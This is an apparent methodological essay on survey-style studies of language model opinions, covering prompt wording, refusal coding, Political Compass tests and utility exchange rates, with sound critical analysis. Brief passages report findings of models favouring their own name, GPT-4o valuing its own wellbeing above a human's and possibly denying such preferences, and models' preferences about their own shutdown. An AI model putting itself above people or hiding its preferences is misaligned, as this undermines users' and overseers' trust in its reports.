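The finding held in some tests. One reader sent the money question through an API, so that personal settings couldn't affect the answers, and got similar results. Others asked about the Jewish duty of charity or about voluntary Muslim giving, and the answers still included some EA advice, typically about one paragraph in five or six. But when a reader described taking a son to hospital and asked how to help less fortunate parents, Gemini's answers contained nothing like EA.

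The author also asked their mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, to write her own prompt. She addressed each model by name and asked what it would do with money to give away, instead of where it would give it. The answers to her prompt scored 1 for ChatGPT, 2 for Claude and 0 for Gemini.

She had also used the free versions, so the author changed one thing at a time to find the cause. The version of ChatGPT explained most of the difference, but both changes in her wording seemed to matter too. Using a temporary chat instead of logging out had no effect.

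Another suggestion was to ask which career would help other people the most. The author objected that this wording assumes that jobs should be judged by their consequences, which is close to what the study was trying to detect. A high score on that prompt would therefore be weak evidence, although the answers were about as EA-like as before.

The reader who wrote the hospital question argued that people rarely ask where to give money without any context, and that much of the online writing that discusses giving without context comes from people close to EA. The author replied that it was still interesting that models default to impartial answers when the prompt gives no context. The tests support that narrower claim, but they do not show that models give EA advice whenever someone wants to help others.

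### A finding that survived most of its tests

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran many more tests of their own finding. In their main task, a model received a list of positive and negative words, such as "love" and "war", and had to write one of two names after each, such as "GPT" or "Gemini". A model without a preference would make the choice that favours its own name about half the time.

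On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o strongly favoured its own name. When the researchers repeated the task through OpenAI's programming interface, the effect disappeared. They suspected that the website's hidden system prompt caused the effect, because it identifies the model as ChatGPT. The table shows the average percentage of words on which GPT-4o favoured "GPT".

| Condition | Against Gemini | Against Claude |
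|---|---|---|
| Website | 98 | 90 |
| Programming interface, no system prompt | 53 | 51 |
| Same, with a line saying it is ChatGPT | 94 | 91 |
| Same, with a line saying it is the rival model | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Adding one line restored the preference, and giving the model a false identity reversed it. Lehr and colleagues then tested other explanations. The line "You are not ChatGPT" often increased the preference for GPT's rival, which suggests that merely mentioning a name does not explain the effect. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased reduced the effect only slightly in GPT-4o and not at all in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The pattern also appeared with an invented model called Kingo and in models from four other developers.

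They also tried three rewordings of the instructions and a new list of words, such as "accurate" and "unreliable", and report that the effect held. The rewordings are weaker evidence of robustness than the changes of identity because they were mild. One did little more than drop the request not to answer randomly.

In a better test, which used a different kind of task, models rated products that ran on a particular model or job candidates who had praised one. They gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons, though the differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

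The finding mostly held up, but it needs rewording. Across most of the variants, GPT-4o favours whichever model the prompt says it is, though the effect is much smaller on ratings than on word associations. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o does not prefer itself.

### The reply that people are sensitive to wording too

Survey researchers have known for decades that wording and order affect people's answers. For example, people tend to agree with statements, and in written surveys they tend to choose options near the top of a list. A defender of survey studies can argue that if such effects don't show that people lack opinions, they don't show that models lack them either.

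Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether language models react to changes in survey questions as people do. They changed opinion poll questions in five ways known to affect people's answers, such as reversing the options or adding "Don't know". They also made three kinds of spelling changes that leave the text readable to people, such as scrambling the middle letters of words. They ran each version 50 times on nine models, all from the Llama 2 family or GPT-3.5.

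None of the nine models matched the human pattern on all five changes, and some shifted in the opposite direction. Misspellings significantly changed the answers of all nine. The Llama 2 models trained for chat generally reacted less than the base models to the changes that affect people, and more to the misspellings.

The spelling result is weaker evidence of unstable opinions than it may seem. A model processes text as tokens, and a scrambled word splits into unfamiliar ones, so scrambling may disrupt a model more than a person. The result does show that models can be sensitive to different changes than people are.

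The reply is right that a model's answers need not be identical across all wordings to show a real tendency, but a study should still test more than one wording. Pollsters often randomise the order of options because order can affect answers. Researchers can't correct for this in models by assuming the human pattern, since people reading a list favour the top and GPT-3.5 favoured the bottom. The size of the effect also matters. If reversing the list changed a poll's respondents from almost all conservative to almost all liberal, the poll would be worthless as a measure of political orientation.

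### Reporting the spread across variants

A report of a survey study should let readers see how much the result depends on the prompt. These rules cover most cases:

1. Print every variant in full, including any that the analysis leaves out, and give the reason for leaving it out.

2. Give the result for each variant, then the lowest, the median and the highest. For the trolley problem, Himmelreich's data would read: "GPT-4o favoured pulling the lever in 14 to 100 of 100 runs across seven wordings, with a median of 55. It did so in more than half the runs for four of the seven." If the report also gives an average, its margin of error should treat the variants as the sample.

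3. Show each option order separately before combining them. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes a sensible way to collect the data, which is to reverse the scale in half the runs. With the small model Phi-3-mini, the two halves differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a combined average alone would have hidden this.

4. For a questionnaire with many items, report the percentage of answers that changed between variants, next to the percentage that changed when the same prompt ran twice. An average can stay the same while many individual answers change.

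5. Fit the claim to the spread. If the same answer wins under every variant, the study can say that the model tends to give that answer to the question. If the winner changes, the claim has to name the wording, as in "GPT-4o usually refuses when the prompt names the trolley problem without describing it".

6. Choose the variants before seeing the results. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the plan in advance and having people try to break the finding. Someone who doubts the result is a good person to write some of the variants, as the readers of the effective-altruism post did after publication.

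## Refusals, forced choices and the coding of answers

Himmelreich reported that GPT-4o favoured pulling the lever in 14 of 100 runs. This count required sorting the 100 texts into Yes, No and refusal, a step researchers call coding. A replicator who copies the prompts but codes the answers by different rules can get a different result from the same model.

### From text to data

Kreutner and colleagues distinguish three methods for obtaining a model's answer. A researcher can read the probabilities the model gives to the option labels as its next token, tell the model to pick a listed option and search its reply for that option, or let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards.

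Reading probabilities takes only one request, which returns the whole distribution. But the method assumes that the model would begin its answer with a label. If it would instead begin with "Sure" or "As an AI", the software compares the small probabilities that remain for "A", "B" and "C".

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable label with the answer that the model then wrote. They used six open models and 414 opinion-poll questions, each with its options in ten orders. The label and the written answer differed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest. Refusals caused some of the mismatches, since the smallest model declined about half the questions in its written answers, but many had other causes.

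One of their prompts showed the expected format with a made-up question and "Answer: C". With this prompt, the largest Llama 2 model gave "C" the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% without an example, while its written answers varied more. In five of the six models, written answers were also steadier than first-token choices when the options changed order. *Look at the Text* (2024) found the same with other changes to the prompt and advises against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

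Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 "decision models", new products that give a probability for each option and write no text. Such a model cannot refuse to answer, so its results may differ from those of a chat model that can, even if both have the same name.

Searching for a letter works well when models keep to the format. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), a pattern search coded at least 98% of answers correctly for every model, based on a hand check of 100 answers per model. Wang and colleagues collected answers from five models that followed the format less closely. Simple matching coded only 55% of these correctly, compared with 99% for a classifier they had trained on hand-coded answers.

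Results also depend on what a study does when its pattern search finds no answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped an average of 17% of answers, including some with correct content, because they did not match its patterns. *ABCD* (2026) picks a random option when the model gives no answer. On a knowledge test, this is like letting the model guess, but in a survey study it would record refusals as opinions.

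A person or another model can classify free text by its meaning, but the categories need rules. "Most economists favour a carbon tax" could count as support for the tax or as a refusal to give an opinion.

### Four ways to count the same refusals

If a researcher asks a model a question 100 times and gets 30 Yes answers, 10 No answers and 60 refusals, the Yes rate depends on how the researcher codes the refusals.

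| What the researcher does with the 60 refusals | Yes rate |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 30/40 = 75% |
| Keeps them in the total | 30/100 = 30% |
| Replaces each with a random answer | about 60% |
| Replaces each with the most common answer | 90% |

The 30% is the right figure for a claim about how often users who ask this question get a Yes, and the 75% for a claim about how often the model says Yes when it chooses an answer. The 75% also estimates how often the model would say Yes if it never refused, but only if refusals are unrelated to which answer it would have given. That is doubtful, because a model may refuse most often when it would otherwise have given the more controversial answer.

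Suppose 100 responses consist of 30 Yes, 10 No and 60 refusals. Without evidence about the refusals, the Yes rate under a forced choice could be anywhere from 30%, if they all became No, to 90%, if they all became Yes. Yes would still be the majority answer if more than 20 of the refusals became Yes. The 95% Wilson interval for 30 Yes out of 40 answers is narrower, at 60% to 86%, but it accounts only for chance variation and not for the refusals.

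This range also makes sense only if each refusal stands in for a Yes or No. If refusing is simply the model's response to the question, then the complete result is 30% Yes, 10% No and 60% refusal. A report should give all three figures in either case.

Leaving refusals out can reverse a comparison between models. If a second model answers Yes 50 times and No 50 times, its Yes rate is higher than the first model's across all runs (50% against 30%) but lower among codable answers (50% against 75%).

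*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, leaves out refusals, then repeats the analysis, replacing each refusal with the most common answer to that question. In the invented example, this check would cover only the top of the range, so a researcher should also try the least common answer.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums in the country's four languages. In Romansh, Mistral Large refused 42% of the questions and voted Yes in 82% of its codable answers. Counting the refusals as No lowers the Yes share to about 48%, and counting them as Yes raises it to about 90%. In German, the same model answered every question and voted Yes on 17%. The 82% is therefore unreliable, but the Yes share is still higher in Romansh than in German even if every refusal is counted as No.

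Refusals also tend to cluster. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of Barmettler's German questions when the prompt gave a short summary and 13% when it gave the full official text. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that a bias test that removes refusals before scoring cannot detect whether a model refuses more often for some groups of people than for others.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, sorted every response by type before scoring it. He asked eight models about outcomes such as their own shutdown, in five question formats. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a usable answer 63% of the time, refused 18% of the time and broke the required format in most of the remaining cases. Another model, Hermes, hit the length limit in 32% of its responses. Raising the limit might fix that problem, but Claude's refusals are a finding in themselves. The main analysis needed complete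 data, so Hung had to drop both models and a third. Its result covers only the five models that nearly always answered or whose gaps left no score missing.

### The dispute over the Political Compass

The Political Compass is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) gave it to ChatGPT 100 times with the questions in random order. They asked ChatGPT to answer as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. Its own answers were closer to those it gave as a Democrat, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT has a systematic left-leaning bias.

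Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (AI Snake Oil) that the study had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. When they asked ChatGPT itself for its opinion on the 62 statements, GPT-4 refused 52 times and GPT-3.5 refused 33 times. When they told the models to pick an option, both gave a direct answer about 80% of the time.

The original prompt was even more restrictive. It required a four-item list for each statement (the statement and the three answers) with no explanation, and the model never refused. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that models comply with such requests because they usually come from software that needs a fixed format. Their refusal count also depends on a coding rule. They classed an answer as a refusal if it only reported the view of a third party, such as economists, and counting such answers as responses would have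 given fewer refusals.

An update to the post describes a more damaging problem that Colin Fraser found. The prompt asked for the Democrat's answer before the Republican's. When Fraser reversed the order, the model's own answers agreed with the Republican's most of the time. Shuffling the 62 statements could not reveal this, because the two parties stayed in the same order.

These objections remove most of the support for the 2023 claim, but they do not show that ChatGPT was neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it might express liberal views to users and argue that finding out requires data on real conversations.

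### Forced choices against open answers

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how forcing language models to pick an option affects their answers. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass to language models, ten of which had used prompts meant to force a choice.

Researchers put 62 statements to ten models at temperature 0, at first listing four possible answers without telling the models to choose one. Four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave one valid answer in total. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave a valid answer 76% of the time.

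Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, yet 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one side. Only six were refusals. Coding all 100 as refusals would have hidden the 22 one-sided answers.

Next the researchers added increasingly forceful instructions, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers, while GPT-3.5 gave them at least 80% of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt included threats. Which models a study can include therefore depends partly on the forcing prompt.

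One study compared forced choices with open answers for GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. Ten prompts presented the options in slightly different words, and ten asked for a text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 statements, and Mistral with 23, in most of the multiple-choice versions but disagreed with them in most of the open ones. No statement went from disagreement in the multiple-choice versions to agreement in the open ones.

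On economic statements, about two thirds of these changes were from a left-wing to a right-wing position. But every change was from agreement to disagreement, so the changes may partly reflect a tendency to agree when picking from a list, or to disagree when writing an opinion piece.

Open answers were also unstable. Rewording the open prompt reversed GPT-3.5's position on 13 statements and Mistral's on 10, compared with 23 and 14 in the multiple-choice format. The open prompts still required a stance, so they don't show what the models write when they are free to stay neutral.

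*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a consistent basis for comparing many models and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different tests. This is a fair reason to use the Political Compass for comparisons if the models comply at similar rates and the conclusion is about forced choices.

### Political leaning in ordinary writing tasks

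*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) did not require models to state a stance. It combined 3,916 templates taken from real chatbot requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. Eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, answered prompts built from 1,000 of these templates, five times each. A language model then rated each text on a five-point scale from only positive to only negative, with a separate category for refusals.

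When the prompt named an issue neutrally, each model took a single position in at least half its texts on more than 70% of the issues, although that position was often neutral. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues for which the study also had American voters' views. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour), their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

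The voters were volunteers on a website, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole. The study is still better evidence of a left-leaning tendency than the 2023 questionnaire, because its requests resemble real ones and did not force a choice. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design in Swedish before Sweden's 2026 election. Of the eight parties in parliament, the Social Democrats were closest to each of the six models tested.

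The wording of open-ended prompts can still influence the result. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared prompts built from templates with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to imitate real ones. He scored the answers from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. When prompts asked neutrally for information about climate change, GPT 5.4 mini's answers leaned towards urgent action by 1.63 points with templates and 0.39 with imitations. Across all 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, the average distance from neutral was 0.48 with templates and 0.07 with imitations.

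Chalkidis blames phrases such as "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which a model can treat as taking a side. He wrote the topic phrases himself, so his figures do not show whether, or by how much, *IssueBench* exaggerates.

### Checking an automatic coder

The Swedish study has 148,302 texts, which is too many for people to read, so studies of this size need software or a model to code the answers. Researchers usually check the automatic codes by comparing them with the codes that people give to a sample.

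Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify each open-ended answer as agreeing with the statement, disagreeing with it or doing neither. Two of the researchers also coded 200 answers by hand. They differed on five, which they settled with a third colleague. GPT-4's codes matched these final labels for 99% of the Mistral answers and 100% of the GPT-3.5 answers.

Raw agreement can flatter a coder when one category dominates. In that sample 79% of the texts disagreed with the statement, so a coder that always chose "disagree" would have been right 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

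κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people code 100 answers, and each finds 90 refusals and ten choices. They agree on 84 refusals and four choices, so their agreement is 88%. Two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The low value reflects a real problem, because each coder counted ten answers as choices but only four of those answers were the same.

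Refusals are often the hardest category to code. On a related version of kappa, the two human coders in the Political Compass study scored 0.93 when they coded whether answers agreed or disagreed, but 0.66 when they sorted the invalid answers. Ten of their 18 differences over the invalid answers were about whether an answer was a refusal.

The choice of coding model also matters. For *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues compared 13 models on 500 hand-coded texts and chose Llama 3.1 70B, which rarely confused positive with negative texts. But it was also one of the eight models being tested, so it coded its own answers. Chalkidis used a majority vote of three models from developers whose models he was not testing. The three agreed closely, but models can make the same mistake, so their agreement cannot replace a hand-coded sample.

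A coder that is accurate on average can still create a false difference between conditions. Suppose the true Yes rate is 60% for both a short and a long prompt. If the coder recognises 95% of the Yes answers to the short prompt and 75% of those to the long one, and never mistakes anything else for a Yes, the coded Yes rates will be 57% and 45%.

In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the answer-extraction software failed to find an answer in 98% of a small Gemma model's Korean responses and 13% of its English ones. Better rules for Korean brought the failure rate below 15% for every model.

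The hand-coded sample should cover each model, language and prompt variant that the study compares. Two people should code it separately, using written rules and without knowing which condition an answer came from. A hundred answers per condition is reasonable, though the true error rate could still be almost 4% even if no errors are found in those 100.

With error rates for each condition, a researcher can correct the results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) bases the correction on sensitivity, here the share of true Yes answers that the coder recognises, and specificity, the share of other answers that it correctly codes as something else:

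corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the long prompt, this gives (0.45 + 1 − 1) ÷ (0.75 + 1 − 1), the true 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for every model in a comparison, because the coder may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

### Reasoning before the answer

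Asking a model for reasons can change its answer if the reasons come first, because the answer then depends on them. Reasons given after the answer cannot affect it. Suppose a model gives its reasons before answering the trolley problem. In 40% of runs it starts with the five lives and then answers Yes 95% of the time, and in the other 60% it starts with the duty not to kill and then answers Yes 10% of the time. Its overall Yes rate is 44%, but the rate could be quite different if the model answered in one word.

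Khan and colleagues found such an effect in their test with cover letters. The effect may also explain some of the reversals in the Political Compass study, since a blog post can set out arguments before it states a position. Longer answers also give a coder more text to misread.

A study should hold constant both whether the prompt asks for reasons and whether the model's built-in reasoning is on. The second is easy to miss because a bare "Yes" looks the same in the data whether it came from GPT-4o or from o3, which reasoned first. Some models don't allow reasoning to be turned off. Hung kept it on for all eight of his models, partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected every request that turned it off. If the original study used one-word answers without reasoning and the replicator's model always reasons, a different result may come from the reasoning. Running a third model with and without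 reasoning would show how large that effect can be.

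## Testing whether the answers measure the claimed trait

A model's answers can be repeatable without measuring the trait a researcher claims they measure. Suppose a researcher asks a model to divide money between itself and a stranger. The model offers half in every run, whatever the sum, and the researcher reports that it is generous. If the model offers nothing when the decision is described as a currency trade with the same payoffs, the original offers may not have measured generosity.

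A stable answer may come from the claimed trait, but also from a habit, a memorised solution or an unintended reading of the question. Four tests of construct validity help tell these apart. The table applies them to the claim about generosity.

| Test | What to run | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Do different measures agree? | A division of money, a ranking of kind and selfish acts, and ratings of statements about sharing | The model looks generous on one measure and selfish on another |
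| Do the answers predict behaviour? | A task in which the model controls a scarce resource and nobody mentions generosity | The model shares no more than models that scored low |
| Does the result survive changes that should not matter? | The same division in a different setting | The offers collapse |
| Is the model reciting a known test or reacting to being tested? | A new game, without signs of an experiment | The generosity disappears |

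If the new version of a test doesn't call for the same trait as the original, failing it is only weak evidence that the original answers didn't measure that trait. Much of the debate in this field is about whether new versions do call for the same trait.

### From paired choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that large models have coherent values and not just unrelated opinions. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They described the outcomes as observations about the world, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders.

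They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. To allow for inconsistent answers, the utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns the result into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. Software searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. Suppose it gives saving one Japanese person a mean utility of 1.00 and saving one American −0.15, each with a variance of 0.5. The means differ by 1.15 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the model would be expected to choose the Japanese person in Φ(1.15), or 87%, of runs.

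The larger models' choices fitted this scheme well. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices produced them in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the two measures agreed fairly well.

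### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

To compare countries, the team asked about different numbers of people and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The utility of saving N people is a ln N + b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so every doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. The exchange rate is the number of Americans whose utility equals that of one Japanese person. In the invented example, a is 0.5 for both countries, and b is 1.00 for Japan and −0.15 for the United States. One Japanese person has a utility of 1.00, because ln 1 is 0. Solving 0.5 ln N − 0.15 = 1.00 gives an exchange rate of about 10 Americans.

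GPT-4o's real answers also gave a rate of roughly 10, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the model is willing to trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. They used the same method to conclude that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

The exchange rate depends heavily on a, which measures how strongly the model responds to the number of people. Suppose the model still chooses the Japanese person 87% of the time when one life is at stake on each side. If a is 1, the exchange rate is about 3, and if a is 0.25, it is about 100. A model that moderately prefers one country over another and responds little to numbers therefore gets an enormous rate. This may explain a published rate of 6.4 × 10²¹ between two specific individuals.

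A researcher can check a fitted rate by asking the model to make the trade directly. In the invented example, the curves predict that the model will choose one Japanese person over five Americans in about 64% of runs. If it chose the five Americans nearly every time, the curves would be wrong, even if they fitted the other choices well.

### The same question with the deaths spelled out

A reader on an online forum re-ran part of the experiment with the released code and then changed the prompt. In the original, the model chooses which of two worlds it prefers, for example one in which 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness or one in which 500 Muslims are. The prompt leaves out what happens to the other group. The reader's version adds that the other group dies. The table shows GPT-4o's exchange rates with each wording.

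| One life in this group | equals this many lives | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | American | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Nigerian | Japanese | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Atheist | Christian | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Muslim | Atheist | 1.6 | 1.3 |

All four rates moved towards 1, and the order of the groups stayed the same. With the slope and variances of the invented example, the drop from 6.2 to 1.7 would mean choosing the Japanese person in 60% of runs instead of 82%, which is a less dramatic change. With the original wording, the reader's run gave 6.2 where the paper gives roughly 10, so the rate was not very precise even before the wording changed.

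The reader suspected that the model was judging which piece of news was better, rather than which group to save. For example, malaria is rare in the United States, so news that an American has recovered from it suggests that an outbreak may have begun. News of a Nigerian's recovery does not suggest this, so someone who valued both lives equally could still prefer to hear about the Nigerian.

GPT-4o-mini's answers to another question suggest the same conclusion. Given a choice between $30 and a stranger's survival, it chose the money 68% of the time with the options in one order, and its stated reason was that the money would benefit it directly. When the prompt was reworded so that the choice was between $30 with the stranger's death and $0 with the stranger's survival, the model almost always chose the stranger's survival. The 68% figure is uncertain, because the paper's first author always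 got the life-saving answer from the original prompt, and the reader later got different results from the same prompt at different times.

The reader also questioned the claim about selfishness. In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini valued years of healthy life for "you" much more when the prompt did not specify that "you" was an AI assistant. If the model did not take the unspecified "you" to mean an AI, its answers cannot be used to measure how much it values itself.

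### The replies

The paper's first author replied that the team meant the prompt to compare two states of the world against an assumed baseline. Under that reading, spelling out the deaths describes different states, so the utilities need not match. Terminal illness, unlike malaria, is common everywhere, so mentioning it gives little information about the rest of the world. The first author added that the utilities had barely changed with other phrasings or at different points in long records of programming work.

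One of these replies weakens the paper's conclusion, because if the prompt measures reactions to news about the world, the results do not directly show how much GPT-4o values an American life. The first author also argued that the phrase "who would otherwise die" makes the choice between the groups clear. The reader replied that the published chart seemed to come from prompts without that phrase, and the discussion did not settle the point.

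The first author also conceded that the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when the models reasoned before choosing. The first author compared choices made without and with reasoning to fast and slow thinking in people, and agreed that the models have no single utility function. Quick choices may still matter where a model answers without reasoning, but anyone making a claim about GPT-4o's values has to specify which kind of answer it describes.

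### Newer models and other contexts

Pirate Wires published a re-run of the experiment on models current in October 2025, with new categories such as race and immigration status. GPT-5's answers placed almost equal value on saving people from most racial groups, but only about a twentieth as much on saving a white person. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers valued saving a white person at an eighth of saving a Black person. Grok 4 Fast's answers were roughly equal across race and sex. GPT-4o is therefore not the only model with unequal rates, at least with this method.

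One result from the re-run gives reason to doubt that the method measures how much a model values a group. Among the immigration categories, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first and "illegal aliens" second from last, although the two labels describe largely the same people. A valid measure should give similar results for both. The answers may instead reflect the attitudes that usually accompany each phrase in the training text.

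*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's utilities stay the same when it is doing a writing task. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task, and could reason briefly before each choice. The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 means an identical order.

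That figure is high partly because the list includes outcomes as different as nuclear war and small sums of money, which a model would rank the same way in almost any context. Among the outcomes about human lives in different regions, the average correlation was 0.88, and for one model it fell to 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

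Trhlik and colleagues also report that for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This ratio overstates the typical change because it compares the two most extreme of five estimates, each with some random error. The average shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. They calculate a rate by dividing one utility by another, which gives unstable results when the second utility is close to zero. Mazeika's method instead solves for a number of lives.

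It is debatable whether the context should matter. A person who writes a Reddit post may express views that suit Reddit without changing their own. The study's results could reflect a change in the models' values or only in their predictions about what each kind of text should contain. Either way, a prompt that doesn't give the model a job is one more context, and its results may not carry over to the others.

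### What remains of the claim

The order of preferences is the best-supported part of the original claim. GPT-4o favoured Nigerians over Japanese people and Japanese people over Americans with both of the forum reader's wordings. This consistency and the very low rate of cycles are evidence against the answers being random.

The number ten has much less support. It fell to 1.7 when the prompt spelled out the deaths, and reasoning brings the rates closer to 1. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o expressed no preference between any two countries once the prompt offered that option. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), offering four options instead of two also changed which values people's and models' choices seemed to express. When advising on a dilemma, both less often chose options that expressed respect, and models' choice of options that expressed freedom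 fell much more than people's did.

The evidence fits the claim that GPT-4o, when forced to choose without reasoning, tends to favour people from some countries over others. This is still worth knowing because no one has shown that GPT-4o was deliberately taught such a ranking. But "willing to trade" suggests a decision with consequences. According to another forum reader, it would imply that GPT-4o would recommend sacrificing nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person when giving military advice, and would give Japanese lives ten times the weight in charity calculations. The choices between "A" and "B" do not test either prediction.

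### Preferences, advice and work

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested predictions of this kind, though not about nationality, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They had five leading models choose between 72 entities to which a user might donate, then checked in separate conversations whether the preferences predicted what the models did. The correlations in the table compare two rankings of the entities.

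| Task | Relation to the stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Rank 36 of the entities in one list | Correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advise a user which of two entities to support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divide $100,000 between 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refuse to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answer reading questions to win money for an entity | Two models slightly better for preferred entities, one slightly worse, two no clear relation |
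| Complete longer tasks with software tools to benefit an entity | No effect found |

In the first row, two measures agree. As a check, the models also ranked the entities alphabetically. They did this almost perfectly, so they could follow the instruction, and their preference rankings were not just arbitrary lists.

The donation advice is weaker evidence about behaviour than its high correlations suggest, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" are similar questions, and a model could answer both from the two entities' reputations. Still, the advice is what a user would receive. The exchange-rate paper's first author argued in the forum discussion that what a language model says is effectively what it does, which is largely right for advice.

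The refusals are stronger evidence of preference, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Three of the models also gave different reasons depending on the entity, calling the choice personal in at least 96% of their refusals to advise on the entities they liked best and in 51% to 61% of their refusals on those they liked least.

The models' preferences made little or no difference to their performance on tasks. In the clearest case, a model's accuracy on reading questions rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. The longer tasks could not have revealed an effect that small. One set had 16 security problems, which each model attempted five times for each of ten entities. With 400 attempts for the preferred entities and 400 for the others, the test could reliably detect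 only a difference of about 10 points or more if the success rate is near 50%.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs a task done. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results might differ for a model that reasons before acting. They describe a 2025 study by Mikaelson and colleagues that used trade-offs specific to AI systems and found that most models lacked a unified set of preferences.

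### Personality scores and conduct

Personality questionnaires have an extra statistical problem because they give each model only one score for extroversion. Slama and colleagues had 72 data points for each model, one per entity, so they could calculate a correlation within a single model. A researcher using a questionnaire has to compare models to find out whether the score predicts conduct. With five models, even a correlation of 0.85 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. Thirty models would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.5 with 80% power.

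Checking questionnaire answers against behavior also requires models that behave differently. Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write 2,500 texts each, across the same five contexts, and scored the texts on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and six basic emotions. The median difference between models was only 0.3 percentage points, and the ranking of the models depended on the context. Either the models write with very similar personalities or the scoring method misses the differences. In both cases, the text scores would provide little support for a questionnaire result showing large differences between models.

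A better test would measure behaviour that the trait should affect. For conscientiousness, the researcher could give each model a long spreadsheet task with a few errors in the data and count how many it reports. The questionnaire and the task should run in separate conversations. A model that has just rated itself as careful may act carefully because that fits its earlier answers, and the correlation between questionnaire scores and errors reported would then reflect the conversation instead of a lasting trait.

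### Fair offers in economic games

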